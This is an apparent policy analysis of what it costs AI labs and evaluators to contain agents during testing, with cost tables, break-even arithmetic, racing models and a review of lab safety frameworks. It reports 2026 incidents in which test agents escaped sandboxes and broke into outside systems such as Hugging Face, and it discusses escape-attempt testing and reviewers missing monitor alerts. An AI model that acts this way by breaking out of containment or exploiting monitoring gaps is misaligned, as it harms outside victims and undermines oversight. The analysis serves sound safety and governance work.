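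Hosting the sandbox is cheap enough to ignore. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour, on top of tokens, to run an agent session in its own environment. At that rate, hosting a ten-hour run would cost 80 cents, and 2,000 such runs would cost $1,600. The evaluator would still have to make sure the environment was sealed.

The middle estimate for the full package adds 25 percent of inference spending for attacks on the barriers and 10 percent for separate hardware, bringing the computing overhead to 55 percent. The evaluator's 25 percent pays for 50 escape attempts on each of ten new models.

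A lab that needs this computing power quickly may pay more for it. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half its total, and says in its share prospectus that this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

### What is a day of delay worth?

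The value of a day could be almost nothing or more than $20 million, depending on what has to wait.

One method is to count idle computing power. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, by Sacra's account, or $107 million a day. Epoch AI, a research organisation, attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 computing to training models and $2.7 billion to serving customers, so research took about 60 percent. If a pause stops 30 percent of the research and the lab finds no other use for half of that capacity, the loss is

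$107 million × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = $9.6 million a day.

The 30 percent and the half are invented, and the 60 percent has probably fallen since 2025 as sales grew. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day, according to Epoch AI, so it would lose more with the same shares. Its two-week training pause would have cost about $173 million.

These figures may overstate the loss, because labs can often find other work for the computers. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and small experiments are easier to move. A lab that is short of capacity can also let customers use the idle computers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculates that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing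 in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. Some training clusters could presumably earn money during a pause, if the lab can switch them to customer use quickly enough.

Another method is to count postponed revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion comes to $184 million a day, but customers can keep using the current model during a delay. Suppose the new model would raise sales by 10 percent, and the lab keeps 40 percent of the added revenue after paying for the computing that serves customers, which is Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's gross margin in 2025. Each day of delay then costs $7.4 million.

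The growth between quarters gives a rough ceiling on the cost of delaying a release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose by about 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, or $57 million a day. If a single release had produced all of that growth, each day without it would have cost $23 million at the same margin. The loss could be higher if customers left for a competitor, because they might not come back.

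A lab can estimate the cost of a delay from either its idle computing or its postponed revenue. Adding the two would count much of the loss twice, because idle chips hurt a lab mainly by delaying its next model.

If a lab pauses only its evaluations, and no release is waiting for them, each day of the pause costs almost nothing. At $7.5 million a year, the developer's tests use about $20,000 of computing a day, and the staff can do other work. Fortune reports that OpenAI's work on customer products and other research continued during its summer pause. A lab can also slow its testing without stopping it. Axios reports that OpenAI's technical staff said in August that the company was doing this while it upgraded its security.

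All the dollar figures for a developer will date quickly. Epoch AI (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion, or $191 million a day, under its computing and infrastructure agreements in the year to September 2027. The cost of leaving a given share of its computers idle could therefore nearly double.

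A working day costs the small evaluator $16,000 if all 20 people are idle, and $4,000 if a quarter of them are.

### The estimate

Each cell in the two input tables gives a low, a middle and a high value. The values are for a lab that starts with ordinary sandboxes and adds stronger containment to tests it already runs. Each package includes all the measures in the cheaper ones.

Small evaluator:

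| Input | Checks and limits | Sealed | Full | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, staff-months | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 6 / 12 | 9 / 18 / 36 | Assumed |
| Computing overhead, % | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 20 / 65 | 20 / 55 / 100 | 20 reported by OpenAI, others assumed |
| Review staff, staff-months a year | 1 / 2 / 7 | 3 / 12 / 55 | 6 / 24 / 80 | 7 borrowed from UCLA, others assumed |
| Working days of delay | 0 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 20 / 45 | 0 / 30 / 65 | 45 reported by AISI (nine weeks), others assumed |

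Leading developer:

| Input | Checks and limits | Sealed | Full | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, staff-years | 0.5 / 1 / 3 | 2 / 6 / 15 | 5 / 15 / 31.25 | 31.25 from Anthropic's reported head count, others assumed |
| Computing overhead, % | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 20 / 65 | 20 / 55 / 100 | As above |
| Review staff, staff-years a year | 1 / 2 / 4 | 3.5 / 7 / 14 | 7 / 14 / 28 | Assumed |
| Days of release delay | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 14 | 0 / 7 / 28 | 14 and 28 from OpenAI's reported pauses, others assumed |

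The evaluator's 55 staff-months cover one post around the clock, and the developer's 14 staff-years cover three. The developer's staff cost $500,000 a year in the low and middle cases and $1.28 million in the high case. A day of delay costs nothing in the low case. It costs the evaluator $4,000 in the middle case and $16,000 in the high case, and it costs the developer $7.4 million and $23 million.

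In the middle case, the sealed package costs the developer, in millions of dollars,

(6 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 7.5) + (7 × 0.5) + (3 × 7.4) = 3 + 1.5 + 3.5 + 22.2 = 30.2.

The same arithmetic gives the other first-year totals.

| Who and which package | Low | Middle | High | Middle, without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, checks and limits | $24,000 | $56,000 | $224,000 | $48,000 |
| Evaluator, sealed | $97,000 | $388,000 | $2.4 million | $308,000 |
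| Evaluator, full | $244,000 | $847,000 | $3.8 million | $727,000 |
| Developer, checks and limits | $0.8 million | $1.5 million | $32 million | $1.5 million |
| Developer, sealed | $2.8 million | $30 million | $400 million | $8 million |
| Developer, full | $6.3 million | $70 million | $790 million | $19 million |

The high column assumes that everything goes badly at once and the low column assumes that everything goes well, so a real total at either extreme is unlikely.

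The middle figure for the full package is 22 percent of the evaluator's $3.84 million payroll. The developer's $70 million is about 0.1 percent of its yearly costs, based on Anthropic's operating expenses of $17.5 billion a quarter. At the high figure, the evaluator would spend almost as much as its entire payroll, and it would presumably give up its most dangerous tests first. Some laboratories similarly gave up their pathogens when the select agent rules were introduced.

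Biosafety compliance costs offer a loose check. CDC's disputed estimate for one institution was about $270,000 a year in 2026 money. The sealed package costs the evaluator about $260,000 a year, not counting delay, if it spreads the engineering cost over two years. The two figures are close partly by luck, but the sealed-package estimate is at least the right size for a modest institution that takes on a demanding set of rules.

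### Which input matters most?

The next table varies one input to the sealed package at a time, from its low to its high value, and holds the others at their middle values.

| Input | Evaluator (middle $388,000) | Developer (middle $30 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Days of delay | $308,000 to $488,000 | $8 million to $112 million |
| Value of a day | $308,000 to $628,000 | $8 million to $77 million |
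| Review staff | $244,000 to $1.1 million | $28 million to $34 million |
| Engineering time | $340,000 to $484,000 | $28 million to $35 million |
| Price of a run | $372,000 to $548,000 | $29 million to $42 million |
| Monitoring share | $373,000 to $433,000 | $29 million to $34 million |
| Pay | Held fixed | $30 million to $40 million |

Delay matters most for the developer, because one day of it costs about as much as a year of the sealed package's engineering, monitoring and staff. The developer should therefore be willing to spend heavily to keep containment work from delaying a release, for example on a second set of test machines, so that engineers can rebuild one set while tests run on the other.

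Staffing affects the evaluator's costs most, so it can save more by testing only in working hours than by finding a cheaper monitor. But cutting review time is risky. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about its training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A reviewer with twice as many alerts will probably make more of these mistakes.

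The monitoring share is the best-documented input, but it hardly affects either total. It would matter much more if the developer also monitored its training runs. If a developer used a hypothetical $5 billion of inference a year during training, monitoring it at 20 percent would cost $1 billion a year. A developer that reports a very large bill for containment is therefore probably including its training, as OpenAI did in August.

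### Building early or adding it later

If half of the engineering in a retrofit goes into adapting existing tests, an evaluator that builds the sealed package before writing its tests avoids $48,000 of engineering and $80,000 of delay. But it also runs the package for longer, and monitoring and staff cost $212,000 a year. Starting two years earlier adds $424,000, more than three times the saving, so waiting is cheaper if nothing goes wrong in those two years.

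The developer's position is different because delay costs it much more. Building early saves $1.5 million in engineering and $22 million in delay, but adds $10 million in running costs over two extra years. Building early is therefore cheaper even without an accident, as long as retrofitting later would delay a release by more than about a day.

A lab that waits also gives up some control over the timing. AISI and OpenAI both stopped work immediately after their incidents and couldn't finish a set of tests first or choose a quiet month.

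A small evaluator could reasonably start by writing tests that don't need the internet and keeping each test separate from the sandbox, so that it can switch to a stronger sandbox later. This costs little at the start and avoids much of the retrofitting. Live monitoring and on-call staff are expensive, and the evaluator can put them off until it tests models that need them. This works only if someone reviews the decision to wait each time there is a new model.

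### When does containment pay for itself?

Containment pays for itself when the accidents it prevents would have cost at least as much as it does:

required fall in yearly accident probability = yearly cost ÷ cost of an accident.

These yearly costs spread the full engineering cost over two years and leave out delay, assuming the lab builds the package before any accident. Checks and limits cost the evaluator $40,000 a year and the developer $1.25 million. The sealed package costs them $260,000 and $6.5 million, and the full package costs them $583,000 and $14.9 million.

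The cost of an accident is harder to estimate. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so a developer might spend $10 million on an investigation alone. If the accident also causes a two-week training pause worth $173 million, the total is about $180 million, though it is unclear how much of OpenAI's pause the break-in caused. For the evaluator, a nine-week pause that idles a quarter of the staff would cost $300,000, including $120,000 for the investigation. A closure as long as the Army institute's, with nobody able to work, would cost $2.9 million.

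| Package | Evaluator, $0.3 million accident | Evaluator, $2.9 million | Developer, $10 million | Developer, $180 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and limits | 13 points | 1.4 points | 13 points | 0.7 points |
| Sealed | 87 points | 9 points | 65 points | 3.6 points |
| Full | More than 100 | 20 points | More than 100 | 8.3 points |

The table gives percentage points. "More than 100" means that the package would have to prevent more than one such accident a year.

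Whether a lab can achieve these reductions depends on how likely an accident was to begin with. At Anthropic's rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, the evaluator's 2,000 runs have about an 8 percent chance of including a break-in. If an accident would close the evaluator for 36 weeks, checks and limits could then break even, but the sealed package would fall just short even if it prevented every accident. AISI's rate of one run in 12 is the better guide where agents have open internet access. At that rate, an accident is almost certain within the first 50 runs, and the sealed package easily breaks even.

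At Anthropic's rate, the developer would expect about six break-ins a year, because it makes so many more runs. Most would cost far less than $180 million. But the sealed package would pay for itself if it prevented nearly all of them and as few as one in 180 would otherwise have cost that much.

The case for upgrading from the sealed package to the full one is weaker. The upgrade costs the developer an extra $8.4 million a year, so to break even it must reduce the yearly chance of a $180 million accident by another 4.7 percentage points. That is impossible if the sealed package has already brought the chance down to 4 percent. The full package could still be worth the money if a new model was likely to break the existing sandbox, since the sealed package would then leave a much larger risk.

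The full package could also be worth its cost if the calculation included other people's losses. If a break-in would do $1 billion of damage in total, most of it to outsiders, the full package needs to cut the yearly chance of a break-in by only 0.84 percentage points beyond what the sealed package achieves. A developer that counts only its own $180 million loss would stop at the sealed package in some cases where the full one would be better for society as a whole.

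## How do labs weigh containment against competitors?

Competition gives a lab a reason to skimp on containment mainly when containment would delay a model. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 despite competition, but both kept releasing models, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Developers and governments have since written several shared standards for containment, few of them binding.

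### Why a rival matters

A lab bears the losses from delays caused by containment, while outsiders bear much of the harm when containment fails. This would lead the lab to contain too little even without competitors. Competition adds to the pressure because customers who would otherwise have waited for a late model can buy a different one.

Suppose full containment costs a lab $30 million, mostly in delay, while thin containment costs nothing up front but leads to $35 million in expected losses from accidents. A lab without rivals chooses full containment because it comes out $5 million ahead. Now suppose the lab has an identical rival, and that if only one of them uses full containment, the other releases first and takes $10 million of its profit. The table gives the first lab's result in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

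| | Rival contains fully | Rival contains thinly |
|---|---|---|
| Lab contains fully | −30 | −40 |
| Lab contains thinly | −25 | −35 |

The lab does $5 million better with thin containment, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both choose thin containment and lose $35 million each, when they would lose only $30 million each if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same term to the labs' position on slowing down.

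The result depends on the assumption that $10 million of profit moves from one lab to the other. If less than $5 million moved, both labs would contain fully without an agreement. The table leaves out losses to outsiders, so a break-in that cost strangers $1 billion would change none of the four numbers unless the victims sued or a regulator acted. An agreement between the two labs could therefore resolve their dilemma and still leave less containment than outsiders would want.

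Competition hardly affects the cheapest layers of containment, such as checking network settings, because they don't drive customers away. By the estimate above, strong containment costs a leading developer about $8 million in the first year if it causes no delays, which is roughly what the developer loses when a release is delayed by one day. If competition affects containment, it should affect the work that takes weeks.

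### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal treatment of the tradeoff between safety and speed, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

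A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams choose the same level of safety, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

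se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

The chance of a disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. If there are two teams and *e* and µ are both 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. A team with no rival would take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

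| Case | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in these cases. A higher µ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead.

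Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing to field a dangerous military technology. They found that two states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. They concluded that public information is generally less risky than private information. Labs therefore can't assume that keeping their progress secret makes anyone safer.

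How well the model fits containment depends mostly on µ. Suppose full precautions delay a lab by two weeks, while the strongest lab's skill is worth a 12-week head start over the weakest. In the model's units µ is then 6, and for two bitter rivals the chance of a disaster is zero if neither knows any lab's capability, 4 percent if each knows only its own, and 16 percent if each knows both. These inputs are made up, but they show that the 50 percent figure comes from assuming that a lab can make up any deficit in skill by dropping its precautions, which in this example would gain it only two weeks.

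The model has other weaknesses. The teams choose once, can't react to one another, and compete for a single prize, whereas real labs sell competing products for years. *Racing to the Precipice* lists possible refinements, such as different levels of enmity between teams and a process that unfolds over time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the firms equally. The 2026 break-ins instead hurt particular companies, such as Hugging Face, and the labs responsible had to stop some of their own work.

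That last fact fits the model least well, because in the model a careless team is always faster. In 2026 weak containment slowed OpenAI down, since the company had to halt runs, investigate and rebuild. A lab that expects such delays will use stronger containment than the model predicts, even if it cares only about winning.

### When labs can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model in which two firms respond to each other. Each keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good, after which it keeps earning from the technology it already has. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

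A firm keeps going while further progress raises its profits, in percentage terms, faster than it adds risk. If another month of progress would raise profits by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues. If the chance is 4 percent, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. A firm with no close rival has less to gain from each advance, perhaps 1 percent a month, so it stops earlier. (The percentages are only illustrations.)

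Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops then knows that its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. If firms find out slowly enough, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain. A firm that thinks its rival may be reckless has little reason to stop first. Finding out sooner doesn't always help, since it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

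*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, if the winner gains a large enough advantage, rivals keep racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The two models differ on whether fear of a disaster can restrain a race, largely, it seems, because firms in each expect different things of their rivals. A firm gains little by stopping if its rival will cause the disaster anyway.

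At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men to motivate their model.

The labs were slow to disclose the summer's pauses. By 30 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training, but OpenAI gave details only on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Some of Anthropic's higher-risk training environments were very probably out of use at the time, but it did not disclose its own pauses until 31 August, several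 weeks after they began. Until then, OpenAI had no public sign that its main rival had also slowed down.

The comparison is loose, because these pauses were temporary and a break-in during a test is much less serious than the end of an industry. But it suggests that announcing a pause when it starts would be an easy improvement, because it gives a lab's rivals a reason to take the time they need as well.

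### Clauses about rivals

The large labs' safety frameworks openly address competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced that version in April 2025, explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

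Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause. The conditions are stricter than the headline sentence suggests, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The February 2026 version dropped that approach, including the requirement to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safety controls. According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pushed ahead.

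Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the argument in full. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes three promises that depend on rivals:

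- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

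None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, where competition does the most damage in the models above. For that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The promise about a clear lead may rarely apply if rivals stay within a few months of one another.

Opinion on the change is divided. The person who led it writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar ones. The post admits that the old policy still gave many people the impression of a binding promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse. The blogger thezvi is harsher, objecting in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling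 Policy v3* that the new policy doesn't require anything to be done before a release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the same kinds of severe risk. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a safety case before Google deploys a model broadly. Google also acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This is a weaker statement than OpenAI's because it does not give Google permission to drop the measures.

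These clauses mostly concern which models a lab will train or release and with what protections. A lab can seal a test network without giving up a model, so citing a rival's conduct as a reason to leave one open would be hard to justify. The third of Anthropic's promises can even lead to stronger containment, because a rival's better sandbox is now a reason for Anthropic to improve its own. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut back live internet access in October, though nothing published shows that one copied the other.

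### Shorter tests

Competition can also reduce the time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

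Both accounts could be true. Automated tests take less time, but an outside tester who has to design a new test for a new model can't automate the design in advance. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because it found that the shorter interval had favoured frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers still typically received days instead of weeks of access at the end of 2025. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer access takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

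Tighter containment makes this shortage worse, because Anthropic now asks for escape attempts and other checks that take up part of the same few days. Assuming these take two working days, a tester with five days loses 40 percent of its time, while one with 20 days loses 10 percent. A developer that demands the checks without lengthening access makes the test safer but less informative. It could save some of the time by letting testers prepare the sandbox on an older model, but the escape attempts themselves have to be run on the new one.

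In the summer of 2026, at least one developer, OpenAI, slowed the release of a model, Astra, over its cyber capabilities. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the model came out as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the company announced the slowdown. These dates don't show how much of the extra time went to outside testers.

### Did competition prevent the pauses?

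A simple prisoner's dilemma, in which no lab can risk slowing down alone, does not predict the recent pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI held back training for two weeks, and announced this only days after Anthropic had said that it saw no need to pause its own most capable models. It then emerged that Anthropic had paused some training too.

One explanation is that the pauses were short compared with the time between major releases. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, according to Axios, and GPT-6 Astra followed 9 to 13 weeks later, on 3 September. If OpenAI's two-week pause delayed a release by the full two weeks, it would have taken up 15 to 22 percent of that interval. That is a significant delay, but too short to put a rival a whole generation of models ahead. One pair of releases is weak evidence, though, and labs release many smaller models between major ones.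 OpenAI released another model only 26 days after Astra, during its second pause.

In a race, what matters is the difference between the two labs' delays. If OpenAI lost two weeks and Anthropic lost three, Anthropic lost only one week relative to OpenAI. Two labs that pause at about the same time can each avoid losing much ground to the other, even if neither planned it. The three-week figure for Anthropic is hypothetical, because going "several weeks" without some training environments doesn't necessarily delay a model by several weeks.

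Both labs could still have lost ground to other competitors. On 2 September, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal a training pause. This implies that Google, Meta and xAI had not announced one by then, although Meta had disclosed a similar test incident. No Chinese developer had visibly paused either. But Anthropic's own pause was not publicly known for weeks, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that the others carried on as before.

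Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic took only partial measures, such as pausing some training, slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first. These measures don't show whether competitive pressure or confidence in the safety of the remaining work was the stronger motive. A lab would take them if it wanted to halt only what it had to and protect the products that bring in money, or if it had judged the remaining work safe.

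AISI offers a better test of whether competition caused the weak containment, because it is a government institute that sells no models and has no rivals. Its tests had similar gaps, so it is hard to blame the oversight on a race between companies. Competition may still have affected AISI indirectly, through the short time that developers allow for testing.

Competition probably matters more after a lab learns of a problem and has to choose between fixing everything before work resumes and restarting with some repairs unfinished. Anthropic and OpenAI both restarted cyber tests that summer before they had fixed every weakness. Time pressure is a plausible reason, though neither company has given it.

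### Customers, investors and staff

Customers give labs reasons both to invest in containment and to move quickly. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers move to a more capable model. A business that runs agents on its own systems also has reason to avoid a supplier whose agents break into other people's systems. But customers reward containment mainly after a public failure, because they can hardly inspect a lab's test network, whereas they can compare two models' abilities in an afternoon.

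Investors matter more than usual because both companies are preparing to go public. A delay hurts the growth figures buyers will look at, but a serious break-in just before the sale could be much worse. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so the pressure against slowing extends well beyond the labs' own shareholders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, while another found them credible.

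By August, US regulators had put little formal pressure on labs to weigh containment more heavily against competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced a federal review of new models, but it was voluntary and the government had not published its details. Such a review can delay a release without improving containment, unless the reviewers ask how the lab ran its tests.

Staff may be the strongest domestic pressure for caution. Several senior safety people had recently left OpenAI by August, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. At the earlier estimate of $7.4 million per day, delaying a release by two weeks would cost about $104 million, which is about the yearly pay and stock of 80 average Anthropic employees. Keeping staff would therefore justify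 such a delay only if many people would otherwise leave, or if those who left were worth far more to the company than their pay. A handful of leading researchers may well be worth that much more.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. They give competition as the reason, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

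*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by thezvi, includes the letter's full text and a rough count of who signed. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. xAI was absent from the count. Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Willison later put the total number of signatories at 1,324.

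Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses. It probably did not cause the first ones, because OpenAI halted its riskiest runs about a week before the letter appeared, immediately after tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The letter may have made it easier to extend a pause or to admit to one. Pachocki went further in September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

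Critics thought the statement was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, complained that the statement presents an extreme danger as manageable, and he doubted that security measures could contain a self-improving system. His objection concerns future models. Anthropic blames its incidents in the 2026 tests on both a failure of operational security, which better containment can address, and misaligned behaviour by the models.

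Competitors that agree to delay products may also run into antitrust law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI noted when he signed the letter. A company can pause on its own, but a joint pause probably needs some government involvement. Agreeing on how to seal a test environment should be easier to defend legally than agreeing on when to release a model, because the labs could still compete on everything else.

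### Would common rules help?

In the invented example at the start of this section, a rule that made both labs contain fully would leave each of them $5 million better off, and neither would lose sales to the other. The rule would work less well if it left out a third lab. If that lab took $8 million from each of the two, they would each lose $38 million, compared with $35 million under no rule, and would have a reason to resist or evade the rule.

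Someone also has to check compliance, because rivals can see when a lab releases a model but not how its network is configured. Even an honest declaration may be wrong, since Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that their test machines were offline. Inspectors would therefore have to test the connections themselves instead of relying on signed statements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not occasional decisions to slow down.

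The standard with the most immediate force is a private one, the practices Anthropic has asked its outside testers to adopt since August. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, and it is preparing similar ones for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. A tester that refuses presumably risks losing access. The practices don't bind OpenAI or Google, but they could spread because evaluators work for several labs. Once Irregular has built a sealed range for Anthropic, using it for another customer should cost little extra.

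On 12 October, AISI published its own views in a post called *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. AISI can influence developers through its expertise and its agreements with them, but the post doesn't oblige them to do anything. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, is also non-binding guidance. It focuses on higher-risk tests, in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have reduced its safeguards. It is aimed mainly at the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

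The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the most prominent signatories. The Next Web reported in November that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts could help with containment, since Anthropic began searching for its own break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed one.

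Some binding law deals with containment, but only indirectly. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both require a developer to document how it assesses and reduces catastrophic or systemic risks. The European code also requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The technical design of a test network is still largely up to the developer.

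| Standard | Whom it binds | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's practices for testers | Testers that agree to them | Possible loss of access to unreleased models |
| AISI's best-practice post | Nobody | Nothing formal |
| Australia's guidance | Nobody | Nothing formal |
| Paris Call | Signatories, by promise only | Embarrassment |
| California's law | Developers it covers | Legal action, but over documented protocols more than sandbox design |
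| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Closer attention from the regulator |

A voluntary standard can still solve part of the problem if enough labs believe that the others are following it. OpenAI says it will work with other frontier labs on such standards now, with or without government support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, cooperation depends on firms seeing what their rivals do and trusting them to respond sensibly. A containment standard based only on promises would depend almost entirely on trust, while regular outside inspections would let labs see some of what their rivals do.

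### Do fixed requirements favour large firms?

The usual objection to binding rules is that large companies can afford them and small ones can't, and the estimates above support it. Strong containment would cost a small evaluator about a tenth of its payroll in the first year, but a leading developer only a negligible share of its budget. The developers that could most easily meet the rules are among those calling for common standards, so some critics suspect a commercial motive.

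Anthropic's policy recommends that rules on who must provide a risk analysis spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and that one analysis could cover a whole category of models. If the requirements apply only to tests of very capable models, most small developers will never be subject to them, because they have no such models.

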